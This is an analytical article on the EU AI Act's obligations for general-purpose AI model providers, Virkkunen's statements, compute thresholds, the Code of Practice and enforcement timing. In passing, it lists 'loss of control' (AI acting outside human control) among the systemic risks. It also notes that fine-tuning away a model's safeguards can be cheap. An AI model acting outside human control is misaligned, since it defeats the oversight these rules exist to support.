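# Henna Virkkunen on the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models: the duties of August 2025 and their enforcement

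## Virkkunen's role and what the law asks of model providers

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, which can do many different jobs and which other companies build into their own products. Companies that offer such models in the EU have had legal duties under this chapter since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not investigate or fine companies that ignored them until 2 August 2026.

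Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy, is responsible for these rules. Virkkunen, a Finnish politician and former journalist, held several ministerial posts in Finland and then spent ten years in the European Parliament. Besides the AI Act, the portfolio covers chips, cloud computing, telecoms, cybersecurity, parts of migration and defence policy, and the EU's laws on online platforms.

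### What a commissioner can decide

The AI Office supervises model providers day to day. It is part of the Commission, not an independent regulator. The Act defines the Office as a function of the Commission and treats every mention of the Office as a reference to the Commission; artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, an online copy of the text, reproduces the definition. Article 88 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) gives the Commission alone the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The Office is in DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, which reports to Virkkunen.

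That gives Virkkunen considerable influence over enforcement in general. She can set priorities, ask for staff, speak for the policy in public and bring proposals to her colleagues. But she cannot fine a provider on her own, because the Commission decides on fines as a body, and its 27 members, known together as the College, are jointly responsible for them. She told MEPs on 12 November 2024 that "the whole College will take all the decisions together" (European Parliament, *Confirmation hearing of Henna Virkkunen*, 2024, transcript). The College can delegate routine steps to one member or to officials, so not every letter to a provider goes before all 27. A remark by Virkkunen that enforcement will be strict or gentle is a political signal and doesn't decide any particular company's case.

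### What Virkkunen told Parliament in 2024

Before Parliament votes on a new Commission, it sends each candidate written questions and then holds a public hearing. Virkkunen's written answers came out in October 2024. Euronews' *Incoming tech commissioner wants EU to become AI continent* (2024) led with her aim for the EU to become an "AI continent" and her promise to propose, within 100 days, a scheme to give start-ups access to supercomputers.

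The AI Act got less space. In *Questionnaire to the Commissioner-designate*, Virkkunen described it as a set of guardrails that still leaves room for innovation, and promised to prioritise its "timely and predictable implementation". Her language on enforcement was stronger in the next answer, which was about online platforms rather than AI models. There she promised a "rigorous, evidence-based, and determined" approach to the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's two main platform laws, and said she would use all the Commission's enforcement powers.

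In her opening statement at the hearing, Virkkunen said she would see the AI Act "swiftly implemented as an enabler for innovation", and spoke of rigorous enforcement only for the platform laws. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal MEP, then asked whether she would work with Parliament to ensure that the AI Office enforced the Act effectively and transparently. She talked about the bans due to start in February 2025, biometric identification and high-risk applications, and offered to work closely with the committees following the law, but did not mention general-purpose models.

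Those models came up by name only in connection with copyright, where she was more specific. Virkkunen wrote that it was essential for the copyright rules to work in practice, particularly where authors and publishers have opted out of the use of their work for training. At the hearing she told the chair of the legal affairs committee that nobody should make a business out of other people's work without compensation, and she favoured licensing deals between creators and AI companies.

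The significance of the difference in tone is debatable. The platform laws already applied, and the Commission had open investigations against several companies, whereas the duties for AI models were almost nine months away and the fines more than twenty months away. MEPs also asked far more about platforms. She did write, of EU law in general, that even the strictest legislation achieves little unless people follow it. Still, on the AI Act she promised punctuality and clarity, and made no promise of severity.

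Virkkunen also promised to cut red tape, telling the European Parliament that on her first day she would ask officials to list every reporting obligation in the EU's digital laws. The two promises are in tension because much of what the AI Act requires of model providers is documentation and reporting.

Her answers about American companies were another weak point. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese social democrat, asked whether she would stand firm when the time came to fine them. She replied that everyone operating in Europe must respect its rules, and that cases take time because they need evidence. In *Henna Virkkunen wants to boost European investment*, the Brussels news agency Agence Europe judged her clear in most answers but short on detail, and said that she had "skilfully sidestepped" a number of questions about relations with the United States. Those questions matter at least as much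 for AI models as for platforms, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are all American.

At the hearing, Virkkunen told MEPs that the AI Office had 70 people and was supposed to have 130 the following year. (The team for the Digital Services Act had about 100 and was due to double.) By 2026 the AI Office had 140, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, which reported her reply to a question from the Polish MEP Piotr Müller. Müller, who had complained at the hearing that the Commission regulated too much, asked after revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. The headcount grew roughly as planned, but the total doesn't show whether 40 people are enough to check the most capable models in the world.

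### Models, providers and the market

Whether a company owes anything depends on three terms.

A *general-purpose AI model* is one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other systems or applications. The language model inside ChatGPT qualifies because it translates, summarises and writes code, and other firms build it into their customer-service tools. A model that only detects tumours on X-rays is not general-purpose. The duties described here apply to the model, while other parts of the Act govern AI *systems*, such as the ChatGPT application. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

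A *provider* is the person, company, public authority or other body that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market, for payment or free of charge. The law firm Taylor Wessing quotes this definition in its guide *Obligations on GPAI providers*. OpenAI, for example, is the provider of its GPT models. If a ministry hired a contractor to train a model and then released it under its own name, the ministry would be the provider. The rules cover anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based.

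*Placing on the market* means making the model available in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity. A Californian developer does this when it opens paid access to customers in Germany. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, explains that a company also does this when it builds the model into its own chatbot and launches that in the EU, even if it never offers the model separately. There is a narrow exemption for a model used only internally, provided that it is not essential to a product or service for others, its use does not affect people's rights, and it is not a model with systemic risk. The last condition excludes a developer's most capable models.

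The Commission's July 2025 guidelines address borderline cases, such as how much computing power makes a model general-purpose and when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself.

### What every provider owes

Article 53 sets four main duties. The text on the Commission's own site, the European Commission's *Article 53*, gives them in this order.

- **Technical documentation.** The provider must record how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and keep the record up to date. The AI Office and national authorities can ask for it.
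- **Information for companies that build on the model.** It must be good enough for them to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own duties under the Act. The provider may still protect its trade secrets.
- **A copyright policy.** EU law lets developers copy works for text and data mining unless the rightsholder has reserved the right. The policy must include a way to find and respect those reservations, using state-of-the-art technology.
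- **A public summary of the training content.** It must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow a template from the AI Office.

Breaches of some of these duties are easier to see than others. The provider keeps the technical documentation on file until an authority asks for it, and outsiders have no right to see it, so for a year nobody outside could tell whether it was any good. Anyone can look for the training summary and notice that it is missing or thin. Companies that build on the model see the information meant for them, and since the summer of 2026 they have been able to complain to the European Commission if it falls short. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) invites them to report providers that they believe have broken Articles 53 to 55.

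Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if the licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, and if they publish its weights (the numbers set during training) and information on its architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and provide the training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

Article 53 also requires providers to cooperate with the Commission and lets them choose how to show that they comply. They can follow a code of practice until a European technical standard exists, or demonstrate another adequate method for the Commission to assess.

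Article 54 applies to providers from outside the EU, which include most of the well-known ones. Before placing a model on the market, they must appoint a representative inside the EU by written mandate, which gives the AI Office someone within reach to deal with. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the representative must also give the AI Office a copy of that mandate on request. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why.

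### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

The Act adds a second set of duties for the most capable models, those with systemic risk. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to their "high-impact capabilities" that significantly affects the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale from the model to the many products built on it. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group above a certain amount of training compute, and the European Commission can designate others based on factors such as test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools.

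Providers of these models must meet all the obligations above and four more under Article 55. They must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

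The duty on risk covers risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use. But the article uses phrases like "adequate level" and "state of the art", and it sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. A provider could therefore run some tests, write them up and argue in good faith that it had complied. How demanding these duties are in practice depends heavily on what the AI Office will accept.

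As for which risks count, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), a notice from the day after enforcement began, lists these examples:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation
- threats to fundamental rights

Loss of control means AI acting outside human control. The notice mentions it again in the next sentence as a risk that had recently drawn public attention, along with risks to European cybersecurity. Virkkunen's answers to Parliament in 2024 had not mentioned loss of control in connection with AI models.

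### The dates

Models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 law amending the AI Act, delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products, according to the European Commission. Enforcement for general-purpose models still began on the original date.

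| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force. |
| July 2025 | The Commission publishes its guidelines on who must comply, and the voluntary Code of Practice comes out. |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties in Articles 53 to 55 start to apply. |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to investigate and fine providers. |
| 2 August 2027 | Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply. |

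## How the July 2025 guidelines decide who is covered

On 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began, the European Commission published its interpretation of who must comply, the *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A company can use them to answer four questions: whether its model is general-purpose, whether the model carries systemic risk, whether the company counts as the provider, and whether it can use the exemption for open-source models.

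The guidelines do not bind providers. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative reading of the AI Act, and the Commission accepts that each case needs its own assessment. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that prefers another reading will probably have to defend it.

In a statement carried by EUbusiness, Virkkunen presented the guidelines as a help to industry and did not mention enforcement. She said the Commission was "providing legal certainty" and so helping AI companies, "from start-ups to major developers, to innovate with confidence", while ensuring that their models were safe, transparent and in line with European values.

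### Is the model general-purpose?

The Act's definition depends on "significant generality", which nobody can measure directly. The Commission decided it could not list every ability a general-purpose model should have, so it chose training compute as a rough measure. Training compute is the number of arithmetic steps used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Under the Commission's "indicative criterion", a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can either generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

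Compute combines the size of a model and the amount of its training data in one number. For many large language models, the Commission accepts this approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text that the model learns from. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, just over the threshold. Training one with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 360 times the threshold. If both models generate text, both provisionally count as general-purpose.

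The smaller model is close to the threshold. Providers may estimate compute by any method, such as multiplying the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and average utilisation, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore estimate 1.2 × 10²³ in good faith for a model whose true figure is 0.84 × 10²³, which is below the threshold.

The 10²³ threshold comes from a recital (an explanatory passage) in the Act, which mentions models with at least a billion parameters. The European Commission estimated the compute used to train eight unnamed models of roughly that size, at between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³. The model with the most parameters, 3.8 billion, used the least compute, while one with 600 million exceeded the threshold because its developer had used about eleven times as much data. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, by the law firm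 Bird & Bird, notes that the consultation draft had set the threshold ten times lower, at 10²². The Commission raised it after concluding that the smaller models among its original examples were academic and non-profit research projects, which it did not think the rules should cover.

Even the higher figure of 10²³ FLOP covers many models. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cited the research group Epoch AI's count of at least 201 models above it and another 126 that may be.

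Training compute alone does not make a model general-purpose. The Commission gives examples of models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold, that still fall outside the rules. Models that only play chess or predict the weather don't generate the kind of output the indicative criterion requires. A model that only transcribes speech meets the criterion because it produces text, but it is excluded because it can do only one narrow task. The Commission also excludes models that only read text aloud, sharpen images, fill in damaged pictures, or generate music or sound effects. Conversely, a model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can perform a wide range of tasks.

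### Does the model carry systemic risk?

A general-purpose model falls into this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it. The law presumes such capabilities above 10²⁵ FLOP. The 400-billion-parameter model is well over that threshold, and the 10-billion-parameter model is far below it. The Act itself sets the 10²⁵ threshold, whereas the Commission chose 10²³ in its guidelines.

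For this threshold, providers must also count the compute spent on generating private synthetic data, including data they later discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Providers can leave out compute spent on safety evaluations, failed experiments and training a "parent" model whose abilities they then distil into a smaller one.

Once a model reaches the threshold, or the provider knows it will, the provider must notify the European Commission without delay and within two weeks at most. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model would have to notify at that point, perhaps months before the model was finished. The notification must give the compute to two significant figures and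 explain the estimate.

A provider can contest the classification in the same notification, but it must prove that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk. The most natural argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, which the provider can support with actual or forecast benchmark results. Having already reduced the risks is not grounds for exemption, because the Commission regards them as still present and in need of management. The extra duties apply while the Commission decides. If it accepts the argument, they end when it informs the provider, who must notify it again if the facts change substantially. If it intends to reject the argument, it must first send the provider a draft decision and hear its response.

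The Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, so the strength of a provider's argument depends partly on when the provider makes it. As the best models improve, more providers with models just above 10²⁵ should be able to argue that their models don't belong in the group.

There is a legal dispute about whether advanced capabilities are enough on their own. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model must also present systemic risk, which the Act defines separately. The Commission allows providers to argue that a highly capable model poses no such risk, but the only example it discusses is the argument about safety measures, which it rejects.

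The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons. A provider that fails to notify the Commission when required risks designation and a fine.

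*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biological model that generates proteins, even though its training took only 10²⁴ FLOP. But ESM3 would first have to qualify as general-purpose. Proteins are not among the outputs in the Commission's criterion, so it would need the exception for unusually versatile models.

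### Who is the provider after a modification?

If a developer outside the EU supplies a model to a company that builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU, the developer is normally still the model's provider. But if the developer has clearly ruled out use of the model in the EU, the company that brings the product to the EU market takes on the duties instead.

Modified models are a harder case, because thousands of companies fine-tune other people's models, training them further on their own data. The Commission says such a company becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is again compute, with the threshold set at more than a third of the amount used in the original training. The Commission's *General FAQ* says this will happen only "in exceptional circumstances".

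Suppose a company fine-tunes the 400-billion-parameter model. The threshold is a third of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By the same approximation, each token of further training takes 2.4 × 10¹² FLOP, so the company would have to train the whole model on more than 5 trillion tokens to become a provider. Training it on a billion tokens of legal documents would take 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, one five-thousandth of the threshold. The company would then not be a provider, though it might have other duties under the Act for the product it builds.

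Many developers keep their training compute secret. If a company modifying a model cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the European Commission uses a third of the relevant general threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP if it does not.

Oddly, the fallback is stricter than the main rule for any original model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify the 400-billion-parameter model becomes a provider if it cannot find out how much compute the original took, but not if it knows.

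A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. However, if the original model carries systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the safety duties. The reasoning is that the original developer cannot foresee how such a large change will affect the risks.

Compute is a weak test of whether someone who modifies a model should count as a provider. Removing a model's safeguards, for example, can take very little training and still make the model much more dangerous. The underlying standard mentions systemic risk, so the Commission could in principle treat such a modifier as a provider, even though the modifier would not meet the Commission's own numerical criterion.

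### Does the open-source exemption apply?

The exemption lifts the two documentation duties and frees providers outside the EU from appointing a representative there. It applies only if the provider releases the model under an open licence and publishes the model's weights and basic information about it.

The European Commission interprets these conditions strictly. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires companies to get separate permission once they pass a certain number of users. A qualifying licence may require credit to the original developer. It may also restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate.

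The provider can't charge for the model either, and the Commission defines charging broadly. Charging includes offering the model only through the provider's own website with advertising, or requiring users to buy support before they can use it. Collecting users' personal data in return for access also counts, unless the data is used only to keep the model secure. Optional paid services, including premium versions, are allowed.

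The copyright policy and the training summary stay compulsory because little can be learned about the training data from the published weights. The developer of the 10-billion-parameter model could avoid most of the other paperwork by releasing it openly. The developer of the 400-billion-parameter model could do the same only if it also persuaded the Commission that the model carried no systemic risk.

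### How much certainty did companies get?

Virkkunen's promise holds up best for small companies. A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's model on a modest amount of data can be nearly sure it is not a provider. Large developers also got some clear answers, such as what to count and when to notify.

Developers of specialised models still have to judge how many tasks make a "wide range", and developers of models trained with just over 10²⁵ FLOP can't know in advance whether the Commission will agree that their model is no longer among the most advanced. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, an account of later answers from the AI Office, companies have argued that these distinctions are still hard to interpret in practice.

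"Legal certainty" also overstates what the guidelines provide, since the Court of Justice could contradict them and the Commission can amend or withdraw them. Companies did get a fairly good idea of how the regulator would treat them.

### Is compute a good measure of risk?

The main criticism of compute thresholds is that the compute used to train a model doesn't measure what the model can do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) supports thresholds as objective and easy to apply early, but concedes that any fixed number will go out of date as better training methods let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute.

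*Beyond Training* (2026) adds that the EU's threshold doesn't count inference, the computing a model does when it answers. A developer can improve results by letting a model work longer on each problem, without more training compute. The paper cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on three other ways to build a highly capable model below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, and expanding a model. The Commission's counting rules deal with some of this, since developers must include the compute behind any existing weights they build into a new model. But the rules leave out the parent model in distillation, so a small model can gain abilities from one trained with far more compute and stay under 10²⁵. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also points out that the figures come from the companies themselves.

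The Commission admits that compute is "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but considers it the most suitable measure for now, partly because providers can estimate it fairly easily. For systemic risk, the Commission can change the threshold or add others, and can designate dangerous models below it as posing systemic risk. Providers of unremarkable models above the threshold can contest their classification. This approach is reasonable in principle, but how well the threshold works depends on the Commission's willingness to use its powers.

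### Have the thresholds changed?

The Commission has been under pressure to update the 10²⁵ compute threshold but has not done so. An internal note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and moved work on criteria for systemic risk down the list, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that experts and EU governments had called for an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a proposal to raise the threshold to 10²⁶.

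The AI Omnibus appears not to have changed either number. Neither is in the list of changes in the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), which still gave 10²³ as the current figure for general-purpose models in July. In September, *Beyond Training* listed the 10²⁵ presumption as in force. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that it adopts itself and that Parliament or the member states can block. To change the numbers it chose in the guidelines, it only has to amend the guidelines.

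| Question | Present figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model general-purpose? | More than 10²³ FLOP, and it generates language, or images or video from text | Guidelines |
| Does the law presume high-impact capabilities? | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Article 51 of the AI Act |
| Does a modifier become a provider? | More than a third of the original model's training compute | Guidelines |
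| What if the modifier cannot find out or estimate that compute? | More than about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original carries systemic risk, otherwise about 3.3 × 10²² | Guidelines |

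## The year in which duties applied without penalties

People often called the year between the start of the duties and the first possible fines a grace period. They also used the phrase for two separate concessions: the extra time given to older models, and the leniency the Commission promised to companies that signed the Code of Practice. A company could benefit from one of the three without the others.

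### Three different grace periods

Until 2 August 2026 the European Commission had no power to demand documents, inspect a model or impose a fine. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) calls this a "grace period" in which providers could work with the AI Office. The duties still applied, as the Commission stressed in its guidelines. The Commission could already decide which models carried systemic risk, and it expected developers training such a model on 2 August 2025 to notify it within two weeks.

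Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and this extra time covers a model's whole lifecycle. According to the trade news site PPC Land, the Commission counts everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of that lifecycle. On that reading, a company could improve a 2024 model, release the new version in 2026 and still have until August 2027 to comply. Providers of older models don't have to retrain them if information about the training data is missing or would be disproportionately hard to recover, but they must disclose and justify such gaps in their copyright policy and training summary.

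The European Commission described its leniency towards signatories in the Code's first year in two ways. In its questions and answers on the Code, it wrote that if signatories did not carry out all their commitments immediately, the AI Office would assume good faith and "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". This would last until 2 August 2026, when the Commission would start enforcing full compliance with fines. In its general FAQ, the Commission wrote that the Office would "not necessarily" consider that such companies had broken their commitments under the Code. A cautious lawyer would have relied on this second version, in which the Commission promised nothing about the Act itself.

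Companies that didn't sign could ask for patience too. The Commission invited any provider that expected difficulties to explain how and when it would comply, and promised "particular consideration" to companies releasing their first model with systemic risk.

### Three models, three sets of dates

Suppose a company trains three models from scratch and releases them in the EU in March 2025, October 2025 and September 2026.

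| Release | When the duties bind | When a fine is possible |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2027 |
| October 2025 | From release | From 2 August 2026 |
| September 2026 | From release | From release |

The provider of a model released in October 2025 must meet all its duties from the first day, but for about nine months the Commission cannot punish it for failing to do so. The Commission said that from 2 August 2026 it would use fines against providers "not fully compliant on that date". A provider that ignored its duties all winter and began complying in July would therefore probably escape a fine, which gave companies a reason to wait.

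If the September 2026 model carries systemic risk, some of the provider's duties start before release. The notification could easily have been due in the spring, and the provider must assess the risks throughout development.

### What signing the Code changes

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with contributions from more than 1,400 participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while the chapter on safety and security is for providers of models with systemic risk. On 1 August the Commission confirmed the Code as an adequate way to show compliance (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*).

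When a company signs the Code, the AI Office focuses on checking whether the company follows it. The Commission may also treat the company's commitments as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. But signing doesn't create a legal presumption that the company complies with the law. Only a harmonised European standard can do that. A company may opt out of individual chapters, but it then loses the benefits of signing for the parts of the law those chapters cover. It may also withdraw its signature at any time.

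A company that doesn't sign the Code must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests doing this with a gap analysis comparing those measures with the ones in the Code. The company should also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because the Office will know less about how it works.

The Code is voluntary, then, but it is also the yardstick for companies that reject it.

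### Who signed and who refused

Virkkunen invited every provider to join the Code. When it came out, she said it was "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and would give companies "a clear, collaborative route to compliance", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*.

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) put the number of early signatories at about 26 on 1 August. The European Commission keeps updating its list, and its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names 21 companies that signed the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as smaller European firms such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, are not on the list.

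Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. xAI began its explanation, reported in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, by saying that it supports AI safety.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He predicted that it would "throttle" the development of advanced models in Europe and hold back European companies that build on them. He also pointed to a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses had asked the Commission to pause the Act's implementation.

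The Commission generally answers such complaints by saying that the Code creates no obligations and only helps companies meet those already in the Act. That is legally correct, since Meta was free to refuse to sign and did. Kaplan's objection is stronger in practice, because if the Commission measures Meta's own methods against the Code, Meta could still have to justify not following any measure that goes further than the Act.

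The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code of practice. Meta refused to sign, which is fairly good evidence against that accusation.

### Virkkunen on delay

The businesses' letter was part of a wider campaign to postpone the AI Act, and Virkkunen's remarks about it seem at first to change from month to month.

Stopping the clock on the AI Act first came up formally at a meeting of EU ministers on 6 June 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act*. Czechia wanted a two-year delay for everything that did not yet apply, which then included the duties for general-purpose models. Spain's minister preferred "synchronizing our clocks". Virkkunen said that if standards and guidelines were late, "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act". According to Andrews in *Support for AI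 Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*, she also complained that the debate was already making companies less willing to engage.

She didn't say which parts. The duties for AI models were two months away and both the Code and the guidelines were late, so companies could reasonably have thought she meant those duties too.

At the start of July, Virkkunen told Politico that the Commission would decide by the end of August. Out-Law News, published by the law firm Pinsent Masons, said the decision concerned the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software used in recruitment or border control. The decision would depend on whether technical standards were ready.

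On 4 July the Commission ruled out a pause. At its *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), the spokesperson Thomas Regnier said there was "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause", because the dates were in the law. Reporters pressed him about the interview, and one pointed out that the standards, which Virkkunen had apparently expected within a month, were not due until the summer of 2026. Regnier replied that they "will be ready when they will be ready".

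Regnier left open when signatories would have to start applying the Code, though the end of the year was under consideration. The good-faith promise gave signatories much the same relief without changing the legal date.

The duties for models began on time in August 2025. By then the argument was about the high-risk rules due a year later (Bertuzzi, *Time is ticking to stop the clock on the EU AI Act*, 2025). On 22 September a Commission official told MEPs that an "overall moratorium" was not on the table (Euronews, *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act*, 2025). The next day Bertuzzi reported that Virkkunen wanted to keep the original timeline, provided that the standards were ready (*EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*, 2025).

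On 11 November 2025, at the Web Summit in Lisbon, Virkkunen said that the Commission was "really facing challenges" with the August 2026 phase because the standards did not exist yet and companies needed them a year ahead. Kroet (2025) reported in *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty* that she was planning "targeted amendments" but would not say whether they included a pause.

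Eight days later the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, which would delay the high-risk rules by up to 16 months, until standards were available. "This is not about rolling back the rules," Virkkunen said, according to the Indonesian newspaper JawaPos. When Parliament and the member states agreed on a version in May 2026, she said it made innovation easier "without lowering the bar on safety", Finance Connect reported.

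### What the AI Omnibus moved

Article 113 of the AI Act lists when each part of the Act applies, and its point (b) set 2 August 2025 for the duties on general-purpose models. The adopted text of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves point (b) unchanged. It rewrites point (c), on high-risk systems, and makes some smaller changes around it.

The Omnibus also amends Article 111, which covers products already on the market. It changes paragraph 2, on high-risk systems, and adds a paragraph 4. Paragraph 3, which gives older general-purpose models until August 2027 to comply, is unchanged.

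The new paragraph 4 gives providers of "general-purpose AI systems" already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with a rule on marking AI-generated content. That rule covers systems such as chatbots and image generators. The dates for the duties on the models inside them did not change.

The lawmakers' reasons, late standards and the slow creation of national authorities, also point to high-risk systems, because providers of general-purpose models already had the Code and answer to the Commission. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, six days before the power to fine began.

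Virkkunen changed her position on high-risk systems, at least in emphasis. In September she wanted to keep the original date, and in November she proposed to move it. Throughout, she maintained that companies should have standards before the rules applied. She cited legal certainty first as a reason not to prolong the debate about a delay, and later as a reason to amend the law.

There is little sign that Virkkunen reversed her position on general-purpose models. Her June remark was vague enough to include them, but the Commission refused a delay in July, the duties started on the original date, and the Omnibus gave providers no extra time. Their relief came from the AI Office's promises about how it would treat them.

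### Technical compliance dialogues

During the year without enforcement powers, the AI Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which providers of the most advanced models gave it information and discussed with its staff how to better assess and reduce systemic risks. The Office also encouraged companies to talk to it informally while they were still training a model. It chairs a Signatory Taskforce, where signatories of the Code discuss how to apply it consistently.

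The Office planned to continue in the same way. It called the dialogues "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a European Commission notice about the change in August 2026. It said that "nothing changes in August" in that respect, except that the dialogues might intensify. It would use its formal powers where dialogue was not enough.

The Office has sensible reasons to try persuasion first. Testing methods for advanced models are still developing, and a provider may show more of its work to officials who aren't preparing a case against it. But persuasion was the Office's only option until August 2026. Once it became a choice, it had a drawback, because a company that expects long discussions before any formal step has less reason to hurry.

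Researchers and civil-society groups had this worry, and in an open letter they urged Virkkunen and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, to use the new tools "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, said the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

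Outsiders can't easily judge what the dialogues achieved, because the Commission keeps the information it collects confidential. The AI Office says most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it. Independent evidence has to come from a duty that companies perform in public.

### The missing training summaries

The AI Office published the template for the public training summaries on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz's *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) set out a method for grading the summaries.

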